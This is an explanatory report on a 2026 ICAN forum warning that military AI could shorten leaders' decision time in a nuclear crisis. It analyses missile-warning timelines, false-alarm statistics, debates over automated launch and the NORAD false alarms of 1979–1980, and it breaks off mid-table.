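# The Nuclear Ban Forum's Warning That AI Could Shorten Decision Time in a Nuclear Crisis

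## What was said at the Nuclear Ban Forum

The Nuclear Ban Forum is a gathering of campaigners, diplomats and experts that the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) organises around meetings on the treaty banning nuclear weapons. ICAN is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017. The 2026 forum took place on 29 November at Riverside Church in New York, the day before the treaty's First Review Conference opened at the United Nations. The news agency Inter Press Service reported on the forum on 2 December in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026). The article opened with the warning that military AI could give leaders less time to think through a crisis and calm it down.

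The argument came from one speaker, Braulio Fausto, a second secretary at Mexico's mission to the UN who advises on disarmament and non-proliferation. He made it on the first panel of the day, "What We're Up Against: The Growing Risk of Nuclear War". Karim opens by attributing it to the forum as a whole.

### Two treaties

Kuramitsu (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Ban Treaty Members to Meet in November* that the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) grew out of a campaign by civil society groups and states without nuclear weapons. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the text, and it entered into force on 22 January 2021. States that join may not develop, produce, possess, host, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. By September 2026 the treaty had 75 full parties, and another 25 states had signed without ratifying, according to *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* (Kawasaki, 2026), the Japanese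 campaigner Akira Kawasaki's preview of the treaty's review conference. A review conference examines how the treaty is working and how far its parties have moved towards its goals. States outside the treaty may attend as observers.

The nine countries that have or are believed to have nuclear weapons are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. None has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), and all nine boycotted its Review Conference, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026). The treaty binds only its parties, so anyone who uses its meetings to warn about AI in nuclear forces is addressing governments that are absent.

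An older agreement, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), does bind some nuclear-armed states. In force since 1970, it recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and all parties, including these five, undertake to pursue disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The Arms Control Association (2026), a research and advocacy group in Washington, puts the membership at 191 states. The parties also held a review conference in 2026, from 27 April to 22 May. It ended without consensus, according to *PONI 2026 Fall Conference* (2026), a meeting announcement from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The announcement added that New START, the last treaty limiting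 the American and Russian strategic arsenals, had expired, which leaves the two countries with no binding arms control treaty between them.

Supporters of the TPNW see it as a way to fulfil the NPT's disarmament promise. The nuclear-armed states and most of their allies reject it, arguing that the threat of retaliation deters attack and that a ban no nuclear-armed state accepts removes no warheads. At the forum, South Africa's ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo, the president of the Review Conference, called deterrence a "dangerous myth" and said that nuclear weapons cause instability and further proliferation, according to *核禁条約再検討会議成功へ要請* (Kobayashi, 2026), a report in the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper *Akahata*. South Africa once built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, and Mabhongo concluded from this that abolition is ultimately a political problem, not a technical one.

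Fausto's warning holds whether or not deterrence works, because even a government that believes its nuclear arsenal guarantees peace has good reason to fear firing it by mistake.

### From a missile launch to a decision

Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures, sensors and communications that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order. Specialists often call it NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. The process starts with early warning, in which satellites, radars and analysts detect a missile launch and judge whether it is an attack. Satellites pick up the heat of a rocket engine soon after ignition. Radars detect the missile later, once it has risen above their horizon. Officers compare the satellite and radar data, judge how far to trust them, and report that judgment to whoever has the authority to order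 a response.

Decision time is the time the person deciding has left to judge a warning or a crisis and choose a response before events or procedures force one. Detection, checking, convening the leadership and transmitting an order all use the same few minutes, so a delay at one stage leaves less time for the others.

Time pressure is greatest for a state that plans to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after it detects an attack but before the attack lands. Such a state fears that the incoming warheads would destroy its missiles in their silos or kill the people who could order a reply. But launching on warning means its leaders must act on sensor readings, before any warhead has exploded, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight. A state prepared to absorb a first strike and retaliate later, for instance from submarines at sea, does not face the same deadline.

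Decision time also matters in slower crises, when troops are moving and governments are exchanging threats but no missile has been launched. Leaders may then have hours or days to decide. According to Karim, Fausto spoke about crises in general and the chances they offer for de-escalation (steps that make a conflict less violent or narrower), so his point applies to these slower crises as well as to missile attacks already under way.

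Governments usually answer worries about AI with two more terms, "human in the loop" and "decision-support system". An arrangement has a human in the loop if the system cannot act until a person authorises the action. A decision-support system is software that sorts data, describes a situation or proposes options while a person formally decides, so it has a human in the loop by definition. Requiring a human in the loop settles who authorises an action, but not how long that person has to decide or how much of the information on the screen they can check. Fausto's warning is about those two limits, so a state could keep a human in the loop at every step and still have the problem he described.

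### Fausto's argument

Speed comes first in Karim's account. Fausto said that AI's high processing speed could shorten decision-making time, which would reduce human deliberation and opportunities to de-escalate.

Fausto's argument, at least as paraphrased, is missing a step. Faster processing does not by itself reduce the time a leader has to decide. If software sorts radar data in one second where analysts needed a minute, the leader gains 59 seconds. For decision time to shrink, something else must also speed up, such as the adversary's forces or the pace at which the leader's own staff expect an answer once the software has produced its result. The claim is plausible only if something like this happens.

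He also said that AI systems risk embedding biases, misinformation and disinformation directly into military responses. A bias is a consistent skew in a system's outputs, often inherited from its training data. Misinformation is false material that somebody passes on in good faith, while disinformation is false material that somebody plants deliberately, and in a military setting that could well be the adversary. An analyst who receives a false report may doubt it. But if software incorporates the same report into an assessment or a list of options, the people further up may never see it as a separate item that they could question.

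This is related to the complaint about speed, though Karim does not report Fausto connecting the two. Officials need time to check for errors, so a bad input does more harm when the timeline is short.

In any crisis, governments must read the intentions of other states. Fausto said that as states build AI into their defence programmes, governments must also keep track of how complex technological systems behave, and the outputs of those systems depend heavily on data quality and context of use. Karim's wording leaves open whose systems he meant, and both readings make sense. A government has to know how far to trust its own software, and it may also have to guess whether a rival's sudden move came from a decision by the rival's leaders or an alarm from their software.

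The remark about data and context applies especially to nuclear warning, because no state has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack. A warning system must be trained to recognise one using data from test launches, exercises and simulations, and nobody can be sure how closely those resemble a real attack.

Fausto acknowledged, with reservations, that AI could also enhance security by improving situational awareness (knowing accurately what is happening and where), processing vast amounts of data quickly and identifying threats more accurately. Supporters of AI in warning and command systems claim the same benefits. If a system identifies a threat sooner and more reliably, leaders should have more time and less need to guess. In Fausto's account, speed is therefore both a danger and an advantage, and the dispute is over who gets the time that the machines save.

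Fausto's statement is informed testimony. He works on disarmament professionally, and his post gives him a good view of what governments say to one another about AI and nuclear weapons. It gives him no inside view of the nuclear-armed states' command systems, which those states keep secret, and Mexico has no nuclear weapons and therefore no equivalent system. He described a way things could go wrong but gave no measurement of how often it happens or how many minutes a leader would lose, and a panel is not well suited to presenting one. A finding would need data or an experiment that other people could examine and repeat.

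ICAN exists to abolish nuclear weapons, and the four speakers whom Karim and Kobayashi describe, Thurlow, Boldrini, Mabhongo and Fausto, all came from the side that wants the ban treaty to succeed. The other three therefore had no reason to press Fausto on the missing step. Their shared position is no reason to think Fausto wrong, and his concession that AI has benefits counts in his favour.

### The rest of the day

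About 400 people from 40 countries attended the forum, according to *Peace, our choice* (Kawasaki, 2026). ICAN's gatherings have been growing. A meeting in the same church in March 2025 drew almost 300 people, nearly triple the number in 2023, according to Ciani of the news agency Pressenza. The forum's name goes back at least to June 2022, when ICAN held a Nuclear Ban Forum in Vienna alongside the first meeting of the treaty's parties.

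AI was one of several subjects at the forum. Kawasaki wrote that participants shared, above all, a strong sense of crisis about the state of the world and a wish to work together for peace. He highlighted two of the issues awaiting the conference: a trust fund for victims of nuclear weapons and ways to bring in countries that rely on an ally's nuclear protection. His September preview had covered five themes, none of them AI: recruiting more states, helping victims and cleaning up test sites, verifying disarmament, gender, and the treaty's scientific advisory group.

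Setsuko Thurlow, who survived the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, spoke before the panels began. She described the morning of the attack, the darkness after the explosion and the injured begging for water. She wanted the conference to tell the nuclear-armed states in "unambiguous" terms that failing to comply with the NPT is "unacceptable and lawless". She also criticised the Japanese government for staying away, because she thought it had a special responsibility to tell the world about the survivors' experience.

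Laura Boldrini, a member of Italy's Chamber of Deputies, sat on the same panel as Fausto. She spoke largely about the decline of the institutions that states built in 1945 to prevent another world war, and argued that campaigns to discredit the UN and international law had destroyed faith in diplomacy. This bears on the AI warning because extra minutes help a leader only if the leader can do something useful with them, such as reach the other side and believe what it says.

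Boldrini also objected that defence was drawing money away from disarmament, peace campaigns and work on climate change. Alongside her remarks, Karim reports that world military spending reached a record 2.887 trillion dollars in 2025. Karim does not say who published that total; the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute issues the best-known annual estimate of this kind. Karim also gives ICAN's figure for spending on nuclear arsenals, which was 118.8 billion dollars in 2025, 19 percent more than in 2024. By these figures, nuclear weapons accounted for about 4 percent of military spending, and spending on them rose by roughly 19 billion dollars.

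Neither total separates out government spending on AI. Karim writes that much of the surge is driving the development of autonomous weapons, but gives no amount. Boldrini described these weapons as able to select and attack targets with little human oversight. The figures show that nuclear forces are receiving more money, but not how much of it pays for software in warning or command systems.

Boldrini said that some of the weapons governments are now paying for are meant to remain in operation until 2085, and others beyond 2100. Hardware that lasts that long will run many generations of software, so a government that promises today to limit AI in its nuclear forces is making a promise mostly about programs that haven't been written yet.

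### Similar warnings in 2026

Fausto was repeating a concern that others had voiced for months. The most prominent were the Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders who met in Italy in July. Just before the meeting, Asagiri (2026) wrote in an opinion piece, *From the Nuclear Age to the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, that the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly would take place at Castel Gandolfo, near Rome, and that AI experts and civil society groups were also expected. The assembly issued a declaration, and Diaz-Maurin (2026) reported its message in *AI for peace* for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The participants warned that an "AI-nuke nexus" was rapidly eroding human control over existential decisions. They urged world leaders to halt the arms races in AI and nuclear weapons, and called on the public to mobilise before control was lost entirely.

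The laureates' warning overlaps with Fausto's but is stronger. Fausto said AI could shorten decision time, whereas the laureates described a loss of control that had already begun. Whether they were right depends on what armed forces have actually installed. The laureates also wanted to stop a race in AI, while Fausto allowed that some military uses might improve security.

That same month, the Arms Control Association titled a set of remarks *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). In August, Letman's *Faith Leaders Collectively Raise Alarm as AI and Nuclear Weapons Systems Merge* (2026) described religious groups renewing their calls for disarmament as AI complicated the nuclear threat. In October, the association's magazine published *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026), an assessment of how AI had figured in the treaty's review cycle.

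The many warnings issued in one year show that the worry has spread well beyond specialists. They are weaker evidence that the worry is correct, because people who read the same analyses and attend the same meetings tend to say similar things, and repeating an argument adds little evidence for it.

After the discussion at the church, Mexico raised the subject at the conference itself, where it hosted a side event that week with Austria and ICAN on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The UN General Assembly had already passed a resolution on the matter. On 4 December, the last day of the conference, the treaty's 75 parties called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control.

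## How AI could shorten or lengthen decision time

The step missing from Fausto's argument may differ between a missile warning, which leaves minutes to decide, and a slower crisis, which leaves hours or days.

Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) made the same distinction in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that the US Congress had ordered. They called a window of minutes "highly constrained" and a window of hours or a few days "constrained". They held 33 interviews, some with retired commanders of the US nuclear forces, then ran a workshop and two table-top exercises, and they admit that many of their conclusions are subjective. They judged the window of minutes less likely. It would arise if an enemy tried to destroy American nuclear forces, or the people who command them, in a single attack. They thought the United States would most likely face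 a nuclear decision in a regional war in which the other side had already used a nuclear weapon. Pressure would then build over hours or days, with no fixed deadline.

### The arithmetic of a missile warning

In the window of minutes, decision time is whatever remains of the missile's flight after everything else has taken its share:

decision time = flight time − detection − assessment and briefing − sending and executing the order

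Suppose, for illustration, that a missile flies for 30 minutes. Sensors need 2 minutes to register it, officers need 8 to assess it and brief the leader, and sending an order to the crews and launching their missiles from silos takes another 8. That leaves the leader 12 minutes to decide. The table varies two of these numbers.

| Illustrative case (minutes) | Flight | Detection | Assessment and briefing | Order | Left to decide |
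|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant launch | 30 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Distant launch, faster assessment | 30 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 17 |
| Nearby submarine, faster assessment | 15 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Nearby submarine, original assessment | 15 | 2 | 8 | 8 | −3 |

Software that cuts assessment from 8 minutes to 3 gives the leader 5 more minutes. If the missile's flight takes 15 minutes, the leader then has 2 minutes to decide. With the slower assessment there is no time to decide, because the warheads land 3 minutes before any order could take effect. By this arithmetic, AI helps deliberation, and helps most when time is shortest.

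Russian land-based missiles can reach the United States in just under 30 minutes, according to Andrew Brown in a brief for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group. He estimates that the launch process takes 2 minutes for missiles in silos and 12 for those on submarines. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) allows at least 5 minutes for the launch sequence, which leaves 25 for detecting the attack, assessing it, telling the president and deciding. In a fictional scene in the paper, based on open sources, the duty operator has less than two minutes to evaluate and report a warning.

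Estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary widely. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows 2 to 3 minutes at best. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reports analysts' estimates of less than 10 minutes, and Brown repeats a figure of at most 12 from a commission of the disarmament group Global Zero. Lewis and Brown both start from a flight of about half an hour, so they must disagree about how much of it the staff work takes. Subtracting 2 to 12 minutes from the 25 that Falcone and colleagues allow leaves 13 to 23 minutes for detection, assessment and briefing. This calculation is rough because the sources may divide the time differently, but it suggests that these steps take up most of the half hour.

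Software can probably speed up only part of that work. Chambers and colleagues describe an American procedure in which analysts interpret the sensor data and weigh it against the international situation, two kinds of sensor must agree, and officials then hold a conference to assess the threat. Computers can help with the data, but they do little to shorten the conference. Chambers and colleagues concluded that in a large attack even perfect detection would gain only seconds or minutes, because the flight time sets the limit. Lin (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise lists missile warning among the tasks where AI would bring marginal benefit, because physics constrains it. A small gain could still matter, because if Lewis is right about the 2 to 3 minutes, two more would nearly double the president's time.

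Postol (2022), a physicist who studies missile warning, estimated that Russian leaders would have only 7 to 8 minutes of radar warning of missiles from American submarines, a quarter to a third of what American leaders would get. If launching took Russia the same 5 minutes, it would have 2 or 3 left for everything else. Postol attributes the shorter warning to weak satellite coverage, and software cannot analyse a launch that the sensors have missed.

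All these calculations measure the time a state has to fire its silo-based missiles before they are hit, not the time it has to retaliate. Chambers and colleagues point out that American submarines on patrol would survive, that the United States has long had a policy of not relying on launch on warning, and that a president can always wait. The pressure to hurry comes partly from the fear that the president will die before acting. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) noted that getting a valid order from a successor would then be very difficult.

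### How the time could shrink

Since faster assessment by itself adds time, something else has to take it away again.

Leaders may not get the minutes that AI saves. If software assesses an alarm in three minutes, staff may come to expect a decision in the fourth. Falcone and colleagues imagine an operator who used to check each alarm against the sensor's settings and raw data, but whose new system shows only a conclusion. They argue that users come to overestimate such a system's accuracy because attacks almost never happen, so its reports of "no attack" are almost always right. Psychologists call the result automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, adds that the pace of AI could reduce operators to observers. Presenters at a workshop that the Federation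 of American Scientists (2025) reported on were similarly more worried about outputs that are meant for rapid decisions and that nobody can check than about outputs that people have time to check.

American rules, so far as they are public, work against this because one sensor's alarm cannot count as a valid threat on its own, whoever or whatever interprets it. But armed forces relax such rules when time is short. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 US instruction on missile warning that Hayes's institute obtained under freedom of information law. Missiles aimed at troops in a regional war have short flights, so commanders had adopted "assured" warning for them, which means they want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones in return. An operator at these regional stations must take two separate actions to release a report in peacetime,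 but the site commander may drop the second in a crisis. The instruction is old and concerns neither AI nor a decision to launch nuclear weapons, but it shows a military organisation giving up checks to gain speed.

Competition could push both sides the same way. Saltini expects that when a state sees a rival adopt AI, it will do the same, look for another counter or revise its doctrine. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) suggest that nuclear-armed states may deepen their use of AI to respond "at machine speed". Competition does not explain much about the minutes after a warning, because a rival's faster computers do not make its missiles fly faster, so the defender has as much time as before. It makes more sense as an explanation over days. A government that believes its opponent can get from alarm to launch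 order in five minutes has less reason to wait and see what the opponent intends, and the opponent can reason the same way.

During the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, one of which struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues infer that such short warning gives Pakistan a strong incentive to speed up its response with AI. That seems right, although the adviser had good reason to make the strike sound reckless. But Pakistan had so little time mainly because the missile was fast and had a short distance to travel, not because of the AI-based guidance that Su and colleagues say it carried.

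Better tracking of hidden weapons is a more serious worry, because it could impose a deadline for launch decisions on states that now have none. AI might find traces in sensor data that human analysts miss, which could weaken a state's confidence that its submarines at sea or missiles on trucks would survive a first strike. Su and colleagues found this fear in several countries. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that AI and other advances threatened the US submarine fleet, and argued for truck-mounted missiles as insurance. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote that China and Russia increasingly feared for their mobile launchers, and a committee of Britain's House of Lords raised a similar danger. A government that shares this fear can build more weapons, hide them better or prepare to launch on warning of an attack. If it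 prepares to launch on warning, its leaders would for the first time have to decide within the limited time calculated in the table.

Belief that the tracking works, or soon will, is enough for this to happen. This is probably the most convincing route from AI to shorter decision time, but the evidence for it is about fears. Su and colleagues report American claims that China may be moving towards launch on warning, and a retired Chinese officer's statement that China could retaliate before an enemy's warheads land. They found no direct link so far between AI and the early-warning networks that launch on warning needs. In 2019, Chambers and colleagues saw no credible threat to American submarines on patrol.

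Leaders of the state doing the tracking can feel rushed too. Chambers and colleagues describe a crisis in which American intelligence learns that North Korea is about to move its mobile launchers out of their garrison. American leaders might then see a last chance to strike before the launchers disperse. An AI system that finds the launchers only briefly gives leaders a short time in which to strike, but one that could follow them reliably after they dispersed would remove the reason to hurry.

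A faster conventional war would leave fewer days for diplomacy. Chambers and colleagues name three pressures on an American president after an enemy's limited nuclear strike: the chance of further strikes, a worsening position on the battlefield and wavering support among allies. If AI helps armies find and hit targets sooner, the position on the battlefield worsens sooner, while allied cabinets and foreign ministries deliberate no faster than before. The fighting may also destroy warning sensors, leaving leaders with less information as the pressure rises.

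Lin describes how an accident might start in such a war. In 2008 a US warship destroyed a satellite with an interceptor built for missile defence, after the navy changed its software. Lockheed Martin is now adding AI to Aegis, the combat system that controls these interceptors. China could mistake an AI-driven launch against some other target for an attack on its satellites, and states have made no political commitment to keep a human in the loop for anti-satellite weapons. This route fits Fausto's words best, because he spoke of lost chances to de-escalate. It is also the hardest to test, and nobody has measured how many days of diplomacy would be lost in a faster war.

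### The case for AI as the remedy

Those who want AI in command systems often agree that decision time is shrinking, but they blame the missiles.

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) made the boldest version of this case in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. They wrote that Soviet bombers in the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States, and that land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes and submarine missiles to about 15. They expected hypersonic cruise missiles to come next. These fly at least five times the speed of sound and, according to an engineer they quote, might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles were already in service and could take winding routes below radar coverage. Lowther and McGiffin put the president's decision time at six minutes at most, and feared that an enemy who expected Washington to be too slow would be tempted to strike first.

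They considered three remedies before turning to AI. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike, with missiles on roads and railways. It could plan to strike first once intelligence showed an attack coming. Or it could place missiles close to its rivals, so that the rivals faced the same danger and had a reason to negotiate. Each had drawbacks, so they proposed a fourth option. The president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack, and an AI system would then detect an attack, choose the matching response from the approved list and direct the forces. The Soviet Union had built a semi-automatic system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation if its leaders were killed. The American version would go further by assessing the incoming attack itself.

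The scheme saves time in a crisis by moving the decision to peacetime. A president could spend months choosing a response, but would know nothing about the actual attack and would have nothing left to decide once the alarm came. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that nuclear war offers no repeated games from which a machine could learn, and that AI might ease the time problem only "to a small degree". They said that choosing this option was not their main concern. *Strangelove redux* (2019), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, bluntly but fairly summed up the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button.

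O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, first disputed the premise that new weapons give leaders less warning. A hypersonic glide vehicle, which rides a rocket up and then glides and manoeuvres towards its target, is slower over a long distance than an ordinary intercontinental missile. It therefore gives leaders more warning, even if they can't tell where it will land. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast have endangered Washington for decades. He thinks Russia's new weapons are meant to get past American missile defences. Chambers and colleagues, however, support Lowther and McGiffin on one point: American warning radars and satellites are poorly placed to detect and follow cruise missiles and manoeuvring vehicles. Even a slow missile leaves a leader very little time if it goes undetected until its last minutes.

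O'Brien's second objection was that information in a nuclear crisis is unreliable. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned computers' success at the board game Go, where every piece is visible. In a nuclear crisis, the enemy feeds false data to the sensors and then starts destroying the sensors themselves, and O'Brien saw no sign that a machine would cope better than people do. A later article in *War on the Rocks*, which published the exchange, added that a state could also use an automated launch system for aggressive ends.

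Few people now defend automated launch, and the current case for AI is much more limited. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) says that AI in early warning could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate, though false results could raise the risk. Saltini, who is wary of AI in this field, accepts that it could speed up the vetting of possible launches, find launch preparations in satellite images and perhaps distinguish one type of attack from another. General Anthony Cotton, then in charge of US nuclear forces, argued that AI and data analysis provide "decision advantage". Breaking Defense (2025) quoted the remark in its report on a public debate about using AI to gain time for the president. The former US official Chris McGuire goes further in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. He calls the slogan of keeping AI out of nuclear command and control "profoundly wrong"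 because AI could improve early warning so much, and he would reserve only the decision to use the weapons for the president.

These supporters have their strongest case in the period before any missile is launched. CSIS's *Left of Launch* recommends using AI for work far removed from the launch decision, including the search for signs of a coming attack. Chambers and colleagues had already listed better warning of this kind among the most important improvements the United States could make. If officials learn hours ahead that a rival is preparing its missiles, they can gather the president's advisers and review the options before a launch, so the briefing afterwards takes less time. A mistake is also less dangerous at this stage because the warning prompts planning rather than a launch, though analysts may still read too much into what a rival does.

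O'Brien opposed automation, but he supplies the best historical argument that AI could help. In 1962 American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base known for storing nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis, American commanders were therefore planning to bomb and invade an island without knowing that it probably had nuclear warheads on it. With software that linked the two sightings, they would have learned this while they still had days to act on it. Lin agrees that AI could transform crisis monitoring by combining large amounts of varied information, but he doubts it will make anyone more confident about an adversary's intent, which is what leaders most want to know.

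### False alarms and second checks

A fast warning is useful only if leaders can believe it, and real attacks are so rare that even a good detector is usually wrong when it raises an alarm. Suppose that one in every 10,000 suspicious events is a real attack, and that a detector errs 1 percent of the time in each direction. Over 10,000 events it will almost certainly flag the one attack, but it will also flag about 100 of the 9,999 harmless events. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

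(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.01, or about 1 percent

Engineers can improve on this either by building a detector with a hundredth as many false alarms or by keeping the original and requiring a second detector of the same quality to confirm each alarm.

| Arrangement (illustrative) | False alarms per 10,000 events | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 100 | 1% |
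| One detector, false alarms cut a hundredfold | 1 | 50% |
| Two independent detectors that must agree | 1 | 50% |
| Two detectors that share a tenth of their false alarms | 11 | 8% |

Adding the second detector helps as much as a hundredfold improvement in the first, but it raises the share of real attacks missed from 1 percent to about 2 percent. The benefit is this large only if the two detectors fail for unrelated reasons. If one false alarm in ten comes from a fault that fools both, most of the benefit disappears, as the last row shows. This is why the American rules require two sources that rely on different physics, such as infrared satellites and radar, since sunlight that confuses an infrared camera doesn't affect radar.

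AI could accidentally weaken that protection. If one model reads both sensors, or two models learn from the same simulated attacks, both readings could contain the same mistake even if the sensors share no flaw. Falcone and colleagues warn that those simulations would also rely on intelligence about enemy missiles, and that this intelligence may be wrong. Software inside the system also can't correct every fault. In 1979 operators loaded a test scenario into the American warning computers, which then displayed a Soviet attack. Lin argues that AI can't solve this "test tape" problem because the information that it was a test existed only outside the system.

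An independent check also takes time, because radar picks up a missile later than satellites do. If radar confirmed the missile 6 minutes after the satellite reported it, the 12 minutes in the first example would fall to 6. A single detector with a hundredth of the false alarms would give the same confidence without the wait, and this may be the best technical argument for AI in early warning.

To be 95 percent sure that the detector errs on fewer than one harmless event in 10,000, testers would need to see it handle about 30,000 such events in a row without a mistake. There are enough launches to make this possible. Hayes cites a figure of 6 to 20 missiles in a quiet shift at the American base that monitors launches, and hundreds a day during recent wars. But a test on ordinary launches with healthy sensors could not show how the detector performs when an enemy is trying to deceive it, or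 how often it would miss a real attack. According to the 2011 instruction that Hayes analysed, designers can adjust the rate of false reports but never eliminate it.

A crisis can also change how likely leaders think an alarm is to be real. If they come to believe that one suspicious event in 100 is an attack, then by their estimate an alarm from the original, unimproved detector is 50 percent likely to be real. They may be right to raise their estimate. But if they have misread the crisis, they will believe a false alarm that they would have dismissed a month earlier.

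Because the gain in minutes is small, Chambers and colleagues suggested that the United States could prioritise reducing false alarms over speeding up its warnings. Others would remove the deadline. Falcone and colleagues favour retired admiral James Winnefeld's idea of "decide under attack", in which the president could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proved false. They cite simulations in which hundreds of American silo missiles survive a Russian first strike, which makes haste less necessary. Brown wants the president to tell the military to plan on holding back its weapons for days. Either change would let leaders wait for the only infallible check, whether anything explodes, and would give them far more time than software could.

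Chambers and colleagues opposed giving up the option of a prompt launch because they thought it helps deter a disarming attack. *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, published in *War on the Rocks*, defended the option on similar grounds. Lin instead proposes limiting the weapons that shorten decision time, for example by banning anti-satellite weapons and submarine-launched missiles that fly on low, fast paths. He expects that governments would feel less pressure to use AI if they had more time.

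## What past false alarms show

Calculations of decision time are hypothetical, but officers have judged real alarms under the same pressure. The best-documented cases are American. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint command with Canada, collected satellite and radar data at its command post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. It sent its assessments to three other command posts: one in the Pentagon, a backup in Maryland, and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The three posts also received some sensor data directly, so they could check part of what NORAD reported.

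When a warning looked doubtful, officers at the four posts conferred by telephone. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes three levels of conference. Duty officers held a missile display conference to look at the data. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, who could order first steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would bring in the president, but nobody had called one by October 1980.

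### Test data on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack because data from a test scenario had entered the live system. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes the error to a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on declassified records, instead attributes it to a NORAD software test, in which a simulated attack crossed into the live display in a way nobody could reproduce.

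Defence Secretary Harold Brown gave President Carter the timings in a memo now filed as *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). In under a minute, officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command noticed things that did not fit a real attack. NORAD's own staff began to notice them after about a minute. The satellites were working normally but showed no launches, and the radars showed no submarine-launched missiles, though NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. The Pentagon meanwhile called a threat assessment conference, which dismissed the alarm less than six minutes after it began. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes, counted from when the test data appeared.

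Duty officers therefore used almost all of the time. While they were checking, ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, without the president. Harold Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. But *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs and preparing to launch, and Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, says bombers and missiles were on full alert. Crews may have prepared without any change in the formal alert level, which would make Brown's account consistent with that of Forden and colleagues but not with Kimball's.

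The best-known story about these alarms comes from Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA. He wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was woken at three in the morning by a call from his military assistant, William Odom, who said that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched at the United States. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and decided to wait for confirmation before calling him. Odom called back to say the number was 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

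The National Security Archive dates this alarm to November 1979, and Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. Gates blamed it on exercise tapes, which fits November. The hour and the jump in the number of reported missiles fit June better, and Odom wrote after the June alarm that he had listened to the conference call and found it "eerie". Gates may have combined details of the two alarms. On either date, Brzezinski waited for a second source while the president slept.

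Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained to Carter about the dangers of the November alarm and about reports that nobody had told senior American officials about it. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. When reporters asked after the alarms of June 1980 whether Soviet officers who saw American forces going on alert might raise their own alert, a US defence official would not rule it out.

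### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In mid-1980, a chip costing less than 50 cents began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Harold Brown explained in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed the false missiles. NORAD also could not see what it was sending to the other command posts.

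*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the events of the night of 3 June from documents that do not fully agree.

| Minutes after first display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | Strategic Air Command orders bomber crews to board and start their engines |
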